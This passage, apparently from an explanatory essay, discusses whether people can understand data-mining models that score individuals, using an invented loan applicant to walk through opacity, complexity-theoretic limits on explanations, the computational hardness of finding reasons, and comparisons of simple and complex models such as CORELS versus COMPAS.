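# Whether people can understand what data-mining models find out about them

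## How data mining draws conclusions about people, and what understanding them means

Data mining is the use of computers to search for patterns in large data sets. Banks, retailers, insurers and public agencies apply it mostly to records about their customers and citizens, to sort people into groups or to predict whether they will, for example, repay a loan, cancel a subscription or dispute a payment. Statisticians had used the name as a term of abuse since the 1960s, because anyone who searches a data set for long enough will find patterns in it, even if the data are random. The name became respectable only around 1990, as databases came to hold millions of records with hundreds of fields each, far more than an analyst could go through by hand.

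Many of the patterns early data-mining systems found were short rules that a manager could read aloud. Some systems that banks now build produce a long list of unlabeled numbers for each customer. Whether people can still understand such findings depends partly on the findings and partly on what counts as understanding, and writers on the subject have meant quite different things by the word.

### From a customer's records to a decision

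Marta, an invented customer, has held an account with the same bank for six years and is now applying for a loan. The bank starts with a log of events such as card payments, transfers, her salary and a late instalment. An attribute is one recorded or computed fact that a model takes as input. *TREASURE* (2025), a paper on a model of card payments for Visa, describes transactions with five static attributes and sixteen dynamic ones, including the merchant, its city and the amount. At two payments a day with 21 attributes each, Marta's six years of payments come to about 92,000 entries.

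People don't read all 92,000 entries, and most lending models don't use them directly as input either. An analyst first reduces them to a smaller set of named attributes, such as late payments in the past year, months since the newest account opened, or average month-end balance. According to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), a paper on a deployed credit model, most production systems still compress transaction histories this way. This discards much of the information, but a loan officer would recognise every attribute that remains.

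To train the model, the bank takes earlier borrowers whose loans have ended, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match what those borrowers did as closely as possible. The analyst then checks the model on borrowers who were not used in training, because a model can also fit chance patterns in the sample. Given Marta's attributes, the finished model returns a score, a number that expresses a prediction, such as a 7 percent chance that she will default within a year. The score joins her profile, the set of facts, labels and predictions that the bank holds or can compute about her. A loan officer may then receive the score in a report and can weigh it against other things, or software may compare it with a cut-off and send the refusal directly, without anyone at the bank having read anything about Marta.

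Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, divided this sequence into nine steps, with possible returns from almost any step to an earlier one. The search for patterns is only step seven. The earlier steps include learning about the business, choosing and cleaning the data, reducing them to useful attributes and picking a method, and the last two are interpreting and using the results. They thought the other steps were as important as the search, and for anyone who wants to understand Marta's score, those steps may matter more. Somebody decided which borrowers counted as defaulters (those thirty days late, for example, or ninety), which faulty records to drop and which attributes to compute. Those decisions shaped the 7 percent, but few of them are visible in the finished model, even to someone who knows it completely.

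### Four forms of the same finding

How much Marta or her loan officer could follow depends heavily on the form of the model. *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996) compares methods on a toy data set of 23 borrowers, plotted by income and debt. The simplest model is a rule with a single income cutoff, above which the loan is predicted to stay in good standing. The rule misclassifies some borrowers. A neural network can draw a curved boundary that may sort them more accurately, but nobody can state that boundary in a sentence.

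A points table is slightly more complex. An essay in Eurozine describes one that its author wrote by hand in 2008 to keep spam accounts away from a Twitter program. The table's questions included whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets had a link, and whether the account's description contained words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no took one away, and an account with three or more points counted as spam. In data mining, an algorithm sets the points from past cases instead of a programmer guessing them, but a reader can still go through the table and add up the score.

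A large set of decision trees is impractical to work through with a pencil. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. For example, a tree might add 0.3 to the score of someone who has more than one late payment and whose newest account is under six months old. The common method of gradient boosting builds one small tree, then a second to correct the errors of the first, and so on for hundreds or thousands of trees, and adds up their numbers. Marta's path through any one tree takes seconds to trace. But the age of her newest account may appear in 400 of the trees, each time with a different cut-off and next to different attributes, so its total effect on her score can't be stated briefly. Contestants for the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve film recommendations, combined whole models. The Eurozine essay quotes Chris Volinsky, who led one of the teams, as saying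 that his team's final solution combined more than 800 models, with "no way to comprehend that fully".

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a person or thing, and its individual entries usually have no name. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Revolut makes embeddings of its customers. The company hides parts of customers' event histories and trains a neural network to fill the gaps. The trained network can then turn any customer's history into an embedding. A simple linear model, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, then performs strongly in credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting how much a customer will be worth. The linear model has the form of a points table, but its rows would read "entry 212, times 0.03", and no one can tell Marta what entry 212 is.

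*EventGPT* (2026) describes an openly available model of the same general kind. The model computes the embedding for a given date only from events before that date, so a bank can store the embedding and reuse it for other tasks. The same list of unlabeled numbers could then affect Marta's loan, a fraud alert on her card and the offers in her app.

These models are large, but it is less clear how much they detect that simpler ones miss. Without any labelled examples, *EventGPT* scored five events that customers might go through for the first time, and reached between 0.79 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A plain table of how often one type of event follows another, scaled by the customer's recent activity, reached 0.79 to 0.88. *Your Spending Needs Attention*, which combines embeddings with ordinary named attributes, reports a relative gain of 1.25 percent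 on a measure of this kind for predicting loan defaults. That gain is small, though it can be worth a lot of money to a big lender, and the developers measured it on their own product.

### The 1996 definition and the 2013 prediction

Fayyad and colleagues defined knowledge discovery in databases, the larger process in which data mining is a step, as finding patterns that are "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable". Patterns should be understandable either at once or "after some post-processing", which would allow for a chart, a summary or a second program that puts the result into words. They could measure validity as accuracy on new data, and usefulness in dollars saved. They called understandability much more subjective, but suggested that simplicity could stand in for it in some settings, measured, for example, by the number of bits it takes to write the pattern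 down.

They also held that description tends to matter more than prediction in knowledge discovery, whereas the reverse is true in much of machine learning. By their definition, a pattern that nobody can ever understand is not knowledge, however well it predicts. This rules out findings beyond human understanding only in the sense that they don't count as "knowledge". A bank can still refuse Marta because of a pattern that nobody can understand, and models like Revolut's are clearly meant for prediction.

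Seventeen years later, the expectation had reversed. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier (2013), in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, an extract from their book on big data, warned that ordinary people would often be unable to follow the basis for a prediction because it would be "far too intricate". Their best example is a model with 106 attributes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin built to predict which manholes might catch fire. She could explain to managers at the utility Con Edison why it ranked the inspections as it did. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier asked what she could have told the managers if the system had instead generated 601 attributes, nearly all with tiny weights, which together made it more accurate.

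The question is a good one, but it is hypothetical, and the real case behind it could also support the opposite view. No manager holds 106 attributes in mind at once, so if Rudin's explanation worked, it must have worked as some kind of summary. Whether a summary of 601 attributes would have failed would have to be tested. Another of their examples is weaker. They cite Google's test of 450 million mathematical models, run to find a link between search terms and the spread of flu, as a case of scale that "transcends our ordinary understanding". The result was a handful of search terms, which anyone could read, though it remained unclear why those terms and not others were linked to flu.

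Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also contrasted the new models with older software, whose decisions, they said, an expert could always trace. The Eurozine essay gives plenty of reasons to doubt that software was ever so easy to trace. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of a book to incomprehensible programs. Teams write them over many years, and by the time they are in use, most of the programmers have left and no single person understands them. He later cited a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had raised a different worry in 1960. He thought people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but so slowly that their criticism would come long after it mattered.

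So some programs were already opaque before machine learning. Weizenbaum's programs still differ from a boosted model, because somebody wrote each line for a reason, even if that reason has since been lost. A weight in a trained model has its value only because that value fitted the data.

### Why a reader may fail to follow a model

A model is opaque to a reader who cannot trace its results to reasons. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when the bank knows how it computed Marta's score but will not tell her. The second is lack of technical training, as when the bank publishes the code but Marta cannot read it. The third is scale. The bank publishes everything and Marta hires an engineer, but the engineer cannot follow the model either, because thousands of small steps combine in ways that do not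 match how people reason. A disclosure order would end the secrecy, and an expert or a course would make up for the missing training, but these remedies would not do much about scale. The claim that findings can pass beyond human understanding is therefore about scale.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adopted Burrell's scheme and added another kind of problem. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. They call it nonintuitive if people can understand its rules, but the rules rest on statistical relationships that intuition cannot help them assess. Suppose a bank finds that customers who buy petrol on Thursdays repay more often (the example is invented). The rule is easy to understand, but almost nobody could tell whether it is sound, unfair or a fluke. Selbst and Barocas point out that data mining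 is useful precisely for finding such patterns, which are neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, "but simply strange", and that a clearer description of the rule will not help. One has to ask how the model was developed, including who chose the data and which alternatives the developers considered and rejected.

### What there is to understand, and for whom

Four different things hide in the question whether somebody understands Marta's score.

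A loan applicant may want to know what a finding about her means. A 7 percent chance of default means little unless she knows what period it covers, what counts as default and which group of borrowers she is being compared with. She can understand all this without knowing how the model works, just as people can use a weather forecast without knowing how it was made.

She may want to know how the model produced it. That question is about the whole model, so the answer is the same for every applicant. The points table is itself a complete answer, but a model made of a thousand decision trees can be fully described only by giving all the trees.

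Another question is why a particular person got a particular result. Answering it may be much easier than explaining the whole model, because it concerns only one case. Perhaps a single late payment made the difference and the other attributes hardly counted. But it can also be harder than it looks, since a person may know every rule in the model and still not know which fact led to the result.

The last question is why the pattern holds in the world. Late payments may predict default because borrowers are short of money, because they are careless, or because their bank sends reminders to old addresses. Studying the model alone can't settle this, since the model contains only the association. People faced with a nonintuitive pattern can't answer this question, while people faced with an inscrutable model can't tell how it works or, often, why it produced a particular result.

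People connected to a model need these things to different degrees. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) lists six roles: creators, who build the system; operators, who interact with it directly; executors, who make decisions informed by it; decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect; data-subjects, whose records it was trained on; and examiners, who audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. Someone who borrowed in 2019 may be a data-subject in Marta's case without ever hearing of it.

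Most questions about understanding require distinguishing only three kinds of reader. The first is the analyst or manager who acts on a finding, a group that includes the operators and executors. This reader has to know what the score means and when to distrust it, often within minutes. The second is Marta, the person the finding is about, who mainly needs to know why she got her result, whether it rests on a mistake and what she could change. The third is an outsider who checks the model, such as a regulator, a court's expert or an independent researcher. This reader examines how the model works beyond the single case and what supports its patterns. Outsiders have the most time and training, but they are present only if someone has set up an inspection. The same model can be clear to the analyst and opaque to Marta, so whether people can understand it depends on which people and what they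 want to understand.

### A small lending score

Even a tiny model can show how these questions differ. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 50 points, then subtracts 10 for a missed payment alone, 5 for a new account alone, or 40 for both together. The pass mark is 42.

| Applicant's record | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50 | Loan |
| New account only | 5 | 45 | Loan |
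| Missed payment only | 10 | 40 | Refusal |
| Missed payment and new account | 40 | 10 | Refusal |

The last row contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute on the result depends on the value of another. Separately, the two facts would subtract a total of 15 points, so the other 25 come from their combination.

Suppose Marta has both a missed payment and a new account on her record, and scores 10. Her loan officer can check the refusal in a few seconds and knows the whole model as well as anyone ever will. Marta asks how many points she lost for the new account. Five is a defensible answer, because the model subtracts five points for a new account alone. So is 30, because without the account she would have scored 40, though she would still have been refused. An auditor may instead ask why the model subtracts so many points for the combination. People who open an account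 soon after missing a payment may be borrowing to cover old debts, or the lender may have had only a few dozen such customers in its records, who happened to do badly. To find out, the auditor would need the lender's old loan files.

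## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

The invented lending table had four rows, because two yes/no attributes give four types of applicant. Each further attribute doubles the number of types, so ten give 1,024. A lending rule grants or refuses a loan for each type, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

There are fewer than 2⁷⁰¹ texts of up to 100 keyboard characters, since each character takes 7 bits in ASCII. An unambiguous text can state only one rule, so even if every one of these texts stated a different rule on ten attributes, they would cover less than one such rule in 10⁹⁷. Almost every rule on ten attributes therefore has no statement of 100 characters or less, in English or in any notation invented for the purpose.

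The limit is harmless with ten attributes, because 147 characters are enough to give every possible rule its own description. With 20 attributes, a typical rule takes about 150,000 characters to describe, the length of a short book, and with 30 it takes about 150 million.

This limit may not apply to real patterns, because the count gives every conceivable rule equal weight and most of those rules are pure noise. Patterns in people's records tend to be regular. For example, the rule "Refuse anyone with four or more yeses" covers all 1,024 types in under 40 characters. Points tables are also among the rare rules that can be described briefly. If each of ten attributes carries a whole number of points between −50 and 50, there are fewer than 2⁷⁷ combinations of points and pass mark, so an 11-character code could identify any one of them.

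A typical rule on 106 yes/no attributes, the number in Cynthia Rudin's manhole model, would take about 8 × 10³¹ bits to write down, far more than any computer can store. Any model that a company can run must therefore be shorter than a typical rule, but we can't tell from this count whether it is short enough for a person to understand.

### The shortest program

The same rule can be written briefly or at length, so mathematicians use a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the wording. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a model, it is the length of the shortest program that returns the model's result for every input. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The choice of programming language matters little, since a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one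 language into programs in another.

No program can compute this measure for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. People can lower their estimate by finding a shorter program, but they have no general method for showing that they have found the shortest.

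*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Its complexity gap theorem concerns a model f with complexity K(f) and an explanation g with complexity K(g). If K(g) is smaller than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different results for at least one input. The proof is that if f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the program for g would also be a program for f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

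The gap theorem is little more than a restatement of the definition of complexity, and it guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree in at least one case. That case might be a type of customer who doesn't exist, or the disagreement might be between 7.00 and 7.01 percent. Rao nevertheless derives a "regulatory impossibility" result, by which no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read and negligible error at once. That result requires the error to be more than negligible, but the theorem establishes only that it is above zero. The smallest possible error depends on how finely spaced the model's results are and does not grow with the model's complexity.

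The theorem also concerns the function a model computes, which may be much simpler than the model's file. A bank could train a thousand decision trees that together give the same results as a ten-row points table. A short and complete explanation would then exist, even if nobody had found it. An auditor can't rule this out from the file's size, because nobody can compute the function's complexity.

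Nearly all random rules also lack short explanations that are even approximately right. With the same ten attributes, fewer than one rule in eight trillion has a text of up to 20 characters that gives the right answer for at least three quarters of the 1,024 types. Rao's proof shows that for nearly all random rules on many attributes, an explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full table must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this also holds for explanations almost as long as the table, but it can't. An explanation that lists 60 percent of the rows exactly and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong for at most 20 percent of the inputs.

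### More attributes, or a single customer

Most lending attributes are amounts, not yes/no answers, and a score often changes gradually with them. Rao assumes that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two customers. One way to explain such a score is to scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, cut each range into ten steps and write down one score per box. Two attributes give 100 boxes, six give a million and ten give ten billion. With d attributes and a tolerated error of δ, such an explanation takes on the order of (L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ) bits, so its length grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

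This length is always sufficient for an accurate explanation, but Rao treats it as necessary. The lower bound meant to show that it is necessary grows only in proportion to d. The bound also fails for a model that gives everyone the same score, which a few words can describe regardless of the number of attributes.

Some gradual models still need a full-length explanation. One example is a score with a small random bump, up or down, in every box. An explanation with an error smaller than the bumps must record each bump's direction, which takes one bit per box. There is no obvious reason for loan defaults to follow such a pattern.

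Customers don't fill all the boxes either, because income, rent and card spending tend to rise together and many combinations never occur. By another of Rao's theorems, if records with 1,000 attributes lie on a surface with only ten dimensions, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. At ten steps per dimension, that still leaves ten billion boxes.

An explanation for one customer never has to be longer than an equally accurate explanation for everyone, because the general one covers her too. Rao argues that it can be much shorter, because the length needed within a distance r of her grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof is sound where r is at most δ/L, a neighbourhood so small that the score hardly varies inside it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof relies on a program that looks up the right score for each subregion, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those scores.

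Even the sound part is of very little use to Marta, because the explanation in the proof is a single number, her own score. She would learn that applicants almost identical to her also have about a 7 percent chance of default, but she wanted to know which fact had made the difference.

### How much a good predictor has to contain

The gap theorem takes the model as given, so a bank could escape it by switching to a simpler model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask what happens if the model also has to predict well. They prove an inequality for every model, every input x and every outcome y:

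−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The first term is therefore the prediction loss, which is zero bits if that probability is 100 percent, one bit if it is 50 percent, and more if it is lower. The letter e stands for a completely faithful explanation, a text from which a fixed program can recover all the model's probabilities for that input to any desired precision. |e| is the number of characters in the text, and L is now the number of bits per character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the outcome, and c is a constant that is the same for all models and data.

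Averaged over many cases, C(y|x) measures the complexity of the environment. So prediction loss plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot be less than this complexity, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant.

The proof treats the explanation as the first part of a two-part message. Anyone who has the explanation can recompute the model's probabilities. A standard coding method then uses those probabilities to specify the actual outcome in about as many additional bits as the prediction loss. Together, the two parts form a program that computes the outcome from the input, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

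An explanation therefore cannot be both short and completely faithful if the model makes good predictions about a complex environment. Suzuki and Wang would give up complete faithfulness, and they recommend that governments and industry plan on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. They use shortness as a proxy for understandability because nobody can understand a text that is too long to read. But a short explanation is not always understandable. A program that encrypts each customer's number and refuses a loan to everyone whose result ends in zero fits on a page, yet no reader could tell who will get a loan without running it.

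Suzuki and Wang compare the size of large models with how much people can read. They estimate that a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits of English text a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read at that rate. They regard a model of this size as extremely small by 2026 standards. For comparison, the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

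A published model's code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation of it, but one that nobody can read. However, 56 billion bits is the size of the model's file, and the shortest program that does the same job may be much smaller. Four billion bits a year also greatly overestimates how much a person can understand, as experiments with human readers show.

What the inequality means for a bank is less clear. It is most informative when outcomes are long and irregular, as texts and images are. A loan is either repaid or not, so the complexity of a single outcome is a few bits at most, and the constant in the inequality can exceed that. To learn anything, one has to apply the inequality to many borrowers together, treating all their records as the input and all their repayments and defaults as the outcome.

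If 7 percent of a bank's 100,000 past borrowers defaulted, a model that gives everyone a 7 percent chance of default has a total prediction loss of about 36,600 bits and can be explained in a single line. The complexity of the outcomes therefore cannot be much above 36,600 bits, by the two-part message argument. If the bank's best model cuts the loss by a fifth, to about 29,300 bits, the minimum explanation length set by the inequality is at most about 7,300 bits. That is just over 1,000 characters, which a person can read in about a minute.

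For a lender of this size, the inequality can't rule out a good model with so short an explanation, though such a model may not exist. The upper limit rises with the number of borrowers.

Much of the complexity in loan outcomes probably comes from chance events, such as job loss or illness. These events also raise every model's prediction loss, so they don't make a longer explanation necessary. Suzuki and Wang make the related point in an appendix that if one replaces complexity with entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, the inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations.

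The inequality requires long explanations only when outcomes are predictable but irregular, because a good predictor must then contain many separate facts. The appendix gives the example of a single fixed string with no pattern, which a model can predict with certainty only if it has in effect stored the string.

The same paper also shows that the true pattern can be arbitrarily complex while a model with a far shorter explanation predicts almost as well as any model could. The example behind this result is artificial, because the true probabilities differ from simple ones only slightly and for only two outcomes. But it shows that a complicated world doesn't always need a complicated model.

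Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment. For language, they rely on the historical evidence that no program wrote text well enough before large language models, and they hypothesize that no short program ever will. Estimating the complexity of lending would require comparing simple and complex models on the same data.

### The cost of finding a reason

Marta does not need an explanation that reproduces everything a model does. A partial statement about her refusal can still be exactly true. An auditor has more use for a complete explanation, but can also check one property at a time, such as whether an extra late payment ever improves a score.

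*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of a conference paper, shows how hard it is for a computer to find such partial statements. The results assume yes/no attributes and full access to the model.

A sufficient reason is a set of attributes that guarantees the result whatever the applicant's other attributes are. In the small lending table, the missed payment alone is a sufficient reason for Marta's refusal, because with it she can only score 40 or 10, and the pass mark is 42. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. In Marta's case this is also the missed payment, since without it she would have scored 45 and received the loan.

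Neither statement requires deciding whether the new account lowered her score by five points or 30. Separate impossibility proofs apply to methods that do divide a result into shares for each attribute.

For a single decision tree, a computer can find a sufficient reason quickly. It can start with all of Marta's attributes and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the refusal. At the end, dropping any of the remaining attributes would break the guarantee. A different order might have left a smaller set, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The table gives the results for three kinds of model, using "hard" to mean NP-hard.

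| Model | Sufficient reason with nothing superfluous | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change that flips the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Many trees that vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One set of if-then rules | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The last row shows that a sufficient reason is harder to confirm for a set of if-then rules than for a tree, which is surprising because the rules look at least as simple. In a tree, every applicant follows exactly one path, so a computer can check the paths separately. Rules can overlap, so the computer may have to work out whether several rules together cover every remaining case.

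Having many trees is enough to make the problems hard, even if no tree exceeds a small fixed size. The problems become manageable when both the number and the size of the trees are small. Boosted trees add up numbers instead of voting, but a vote is a sum of ones and minus ones, so the problems are also hard for a boosted model with a cut-off.

These results describe worst cases, and a particular bank's model may be much easier to handle. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that a computer can find small counterfactual changes for any model that returns its results quickly, by trying them all. With 100 yes/no attributes, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and each takes one run of the model. This method is impractical for a sufficient reason, which must hold for every possible applicant who shares the chosen values. If it fixes ten of the 100 attributes, the others can be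 combined in 2⁹⁰ ways.

Trying every change works less well on a raw event history such as Marta's 92,000 entries. Even if each entry had only one alternative value and the model ran a thousand times a second, testing every change to a single entry would take a minute and a half, every change to two entries seven weeks, and every change to three about 4,000 years.

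## Whether simple models can match complex ones on the same data

Anyone with a bank's lending records can test whether a simple model matches a complex one by fitting both to the records and counting their errors. The statistician Leo Breiman expected the complex model to make fewer errors. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which combines the votes of perhaps 100 trees grown with some randomness, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

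Breiman tested both on ten data sets, measuring the error on cases he had kept out of the training data. The forest had a lower error on all ten, but the margins varied widely, as five of his results show.

| Task | Attributes | Error of forest | Error of single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 16 | 3.4% | 12.4% |
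| Handwritten digits | 256 | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful attributes such as age or the number of late payments. She wrote that neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better on such tables than a short list of rules or logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability. She accepted that deep learning had brought large gains in image recognition.

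The digits in Breiman's table are therefore weak evidence against her claim, because their 256 attributes are the shades of single pixels. The diabetes result supports it. But the breast cancer data have only nine attributes, and the forest still halved the error.

Rudin has a good objection to comparisons of this kind. Breiman grew his single trees with CART, a 1984 method that picks one test at a time and never checks whether a different tree would have been better overall. She wrote that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would have been just as accurate. A forest that is more accurate than a CART tree may therefore not be more accurate than the best tree of the same size.

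She also questioned the value of comparing algorithms on a fixed data set. In her work on New York's electrical grid, which produced the manhole model, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Larger gains came from using a model's results to find errors in the records and then reprocessing the data, which is easier with a readable model. The most accurate models her team found were small. This partly answers Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, who had asked what she could have told the managers if 601 attributes had predicted better, since by her account the opaque models never had much of an advantage there.

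One of Breiman's own projects supports the same conclusion. In the 1970s he tried to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, to predict whether it contained chlorine. Standard methods worked poorly because the records varied in length. He then studied what chlorine looks like in a spectrum and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a program could answer for a record of any length. A single decision tree built on those questions was 95 percent accurate. Someone who knows the subject can apparently do much of what a complex model would otherwise do, but this takes time, and Rudin concedes that many organisations don't have analysts who can do it.

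### Many models with almost the same error

Breiman also observed that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event, and the case for simple models now relies on it. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five attributes from 30, and he found that many of the resulting formulas usually come within 1 percent of the best one's error. He gave three such formulas as an illustration, and only one attribute appeared in more than one of them. When he removed 2 or 3 percent of the data at random, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, all about equally good.

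The set of near-best models, or Rashomon set, is

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where f is any model of a chosen class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, L(f) is its error, f* is the model with the lowest error in the class, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. If the best tree is wrong about 10 percent of borrowers and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong about 10.5 percent or fewer.

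When many models predict almost as well as the best one, it is more likely that at least one of them is simple. Suppose there are a million possible models, and 1,000 of them are short enough for a loan officer to follow. If one model in a hundred is near-best, and short models are as likely to be near-best as the others, about ten short models should be near-best. If only one model in a million is near-best, the expected number of short ones falls to 0.001.

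Having many near-best models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple, because the short models may all be less accurate than the rest. Suppose borrowers default exactly when an odd number of six warning signs applies to them, and all combinations of signs are equally common. A tree that tests all six signs is always right, and there are at least 720 such trees, because the signs can be tested in any order. Any model that leaves out even one sign does no better than a coin toss, so none of the near-best models is short. Real defaults are very unlikely to follow such a rule.

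*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns the idea into a test that a bank could run. Measuring the whole set of near-best models is usually impractical, but training several standard algorithms is easy. In the paper's experiments, when that set was large, most algorithms performed about equally well and simple, accurate models existed. So if boosted trees, a random forest and logistic regression perform about equally well on the loan data, it is probably worth paying someone to look for a ten-line points table.

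*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measures what share of the models in a class perform nearly as well as the best one in that class. It compares trees and linear models of different complexity on 19 data sets, and argues that this share is larger in simpler classes. A larger share makes a good simple model easier to find, but that model may not be as good as a complex one. For example, a model can perform nearly as well as the best four-leaf tree and still be far worse than a forest. The paper says only that even simpler models that perform well "may exist".

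If chance events such as job losses and illnesses cause most loan defaults, a complicated model has fewer real patterns to find. Simple models are therefore fairly promising for lending, at least compared with reading handwriting, where the picture contains almost all the information needed to find the right answer.

Because of the Rashomon effect, two points tables may be equally accurate over all borrowers and still disagree about Marta, or refuse her for different reasons. The bank can accurately explain the table it chose, but she could have got the loan under another table that served the bank equally well.

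### The rule list and COMPAS

The best-known comparison of a simple model with a complex one comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. Rudin compared it with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

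CORELS, an algorithm that her group helped to develop, found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It took less than a minute to find the best list for Broward County and prove that no other list scored better on this measure, whereas CART does not provide such a proof.

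Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives in the Broward County data. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent of forms with three entries.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex models than its fame suggests, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that 127 more entries and a licence fee brought no measurable gain in accuracy in one county. Rudin's more relevant claim is that standard machine-learning methods predict re-arrest, under many definitions of it, about as well as interpretable ones. Even if two models are equally accurate, both may predict poorly,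 since they may match only because the records contain little useful information.

A defence lawyer could also object to the three rules immediately, because they predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man in the data, including one with no earlier offence. A judge can at least see this in a readable model and decide whether it is acceptable.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that newer comparisons on tabular data usually use boosted models as the standard to beat. Neural networks outperform other models on images and text but have often struggled to match boosted trees on tables. The paper proposes XNNTAB, a neural network that learns interpretable combinations of attributes and bases its predictions directly on them.

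Another candidate is the explainable boosting machine. It also adds up many small trees, but in its basic form each tree tests only one attribute. If the 400 trees that used the age of Marta's newest account tested nothing else, they would combine into a single curve showing how many points the account adds or subtracts at each age. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls this machine competitive with forests and with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. In one test, the models predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The comparison comes from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that provides the machine, so an independent test would be useful.

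Another approach uses tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables of data. A bank gives such a network the records of its past borrowers along with Marta's, and without further training the network predicts whether she will default. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of these networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If the network gives equal weight to 100 past borrowers and none to the rest, and seven of the 100 defaulted, Marta's predicted risk is 7 percent. On 55 data sets, the altered networks performed about as well as the originals.

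Their measure of how easily a person can inspect a prediction is, roughly, the number of past cases that contribute meaningfully to it. A loan officer can look through ten old files, but hardly through 5,000. Even with ten, the officer learns which borrowers the network treated as similar to Marta but not why, because the rest of the network is still opaque. The bank also could not simply show Marta those files. The method therefore lost no accuracy, but it lets people understand much less than a points table does.

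Models described as "on a par" or "competitive" can still differ enough to matter to a lender. An error rate one percentage point higher means 1,000 more mistakes among 100,000 applicants. A bank may reasonably pay for the better model even if a researcher reasonably calls the gap small.

### Models that start from the raw events

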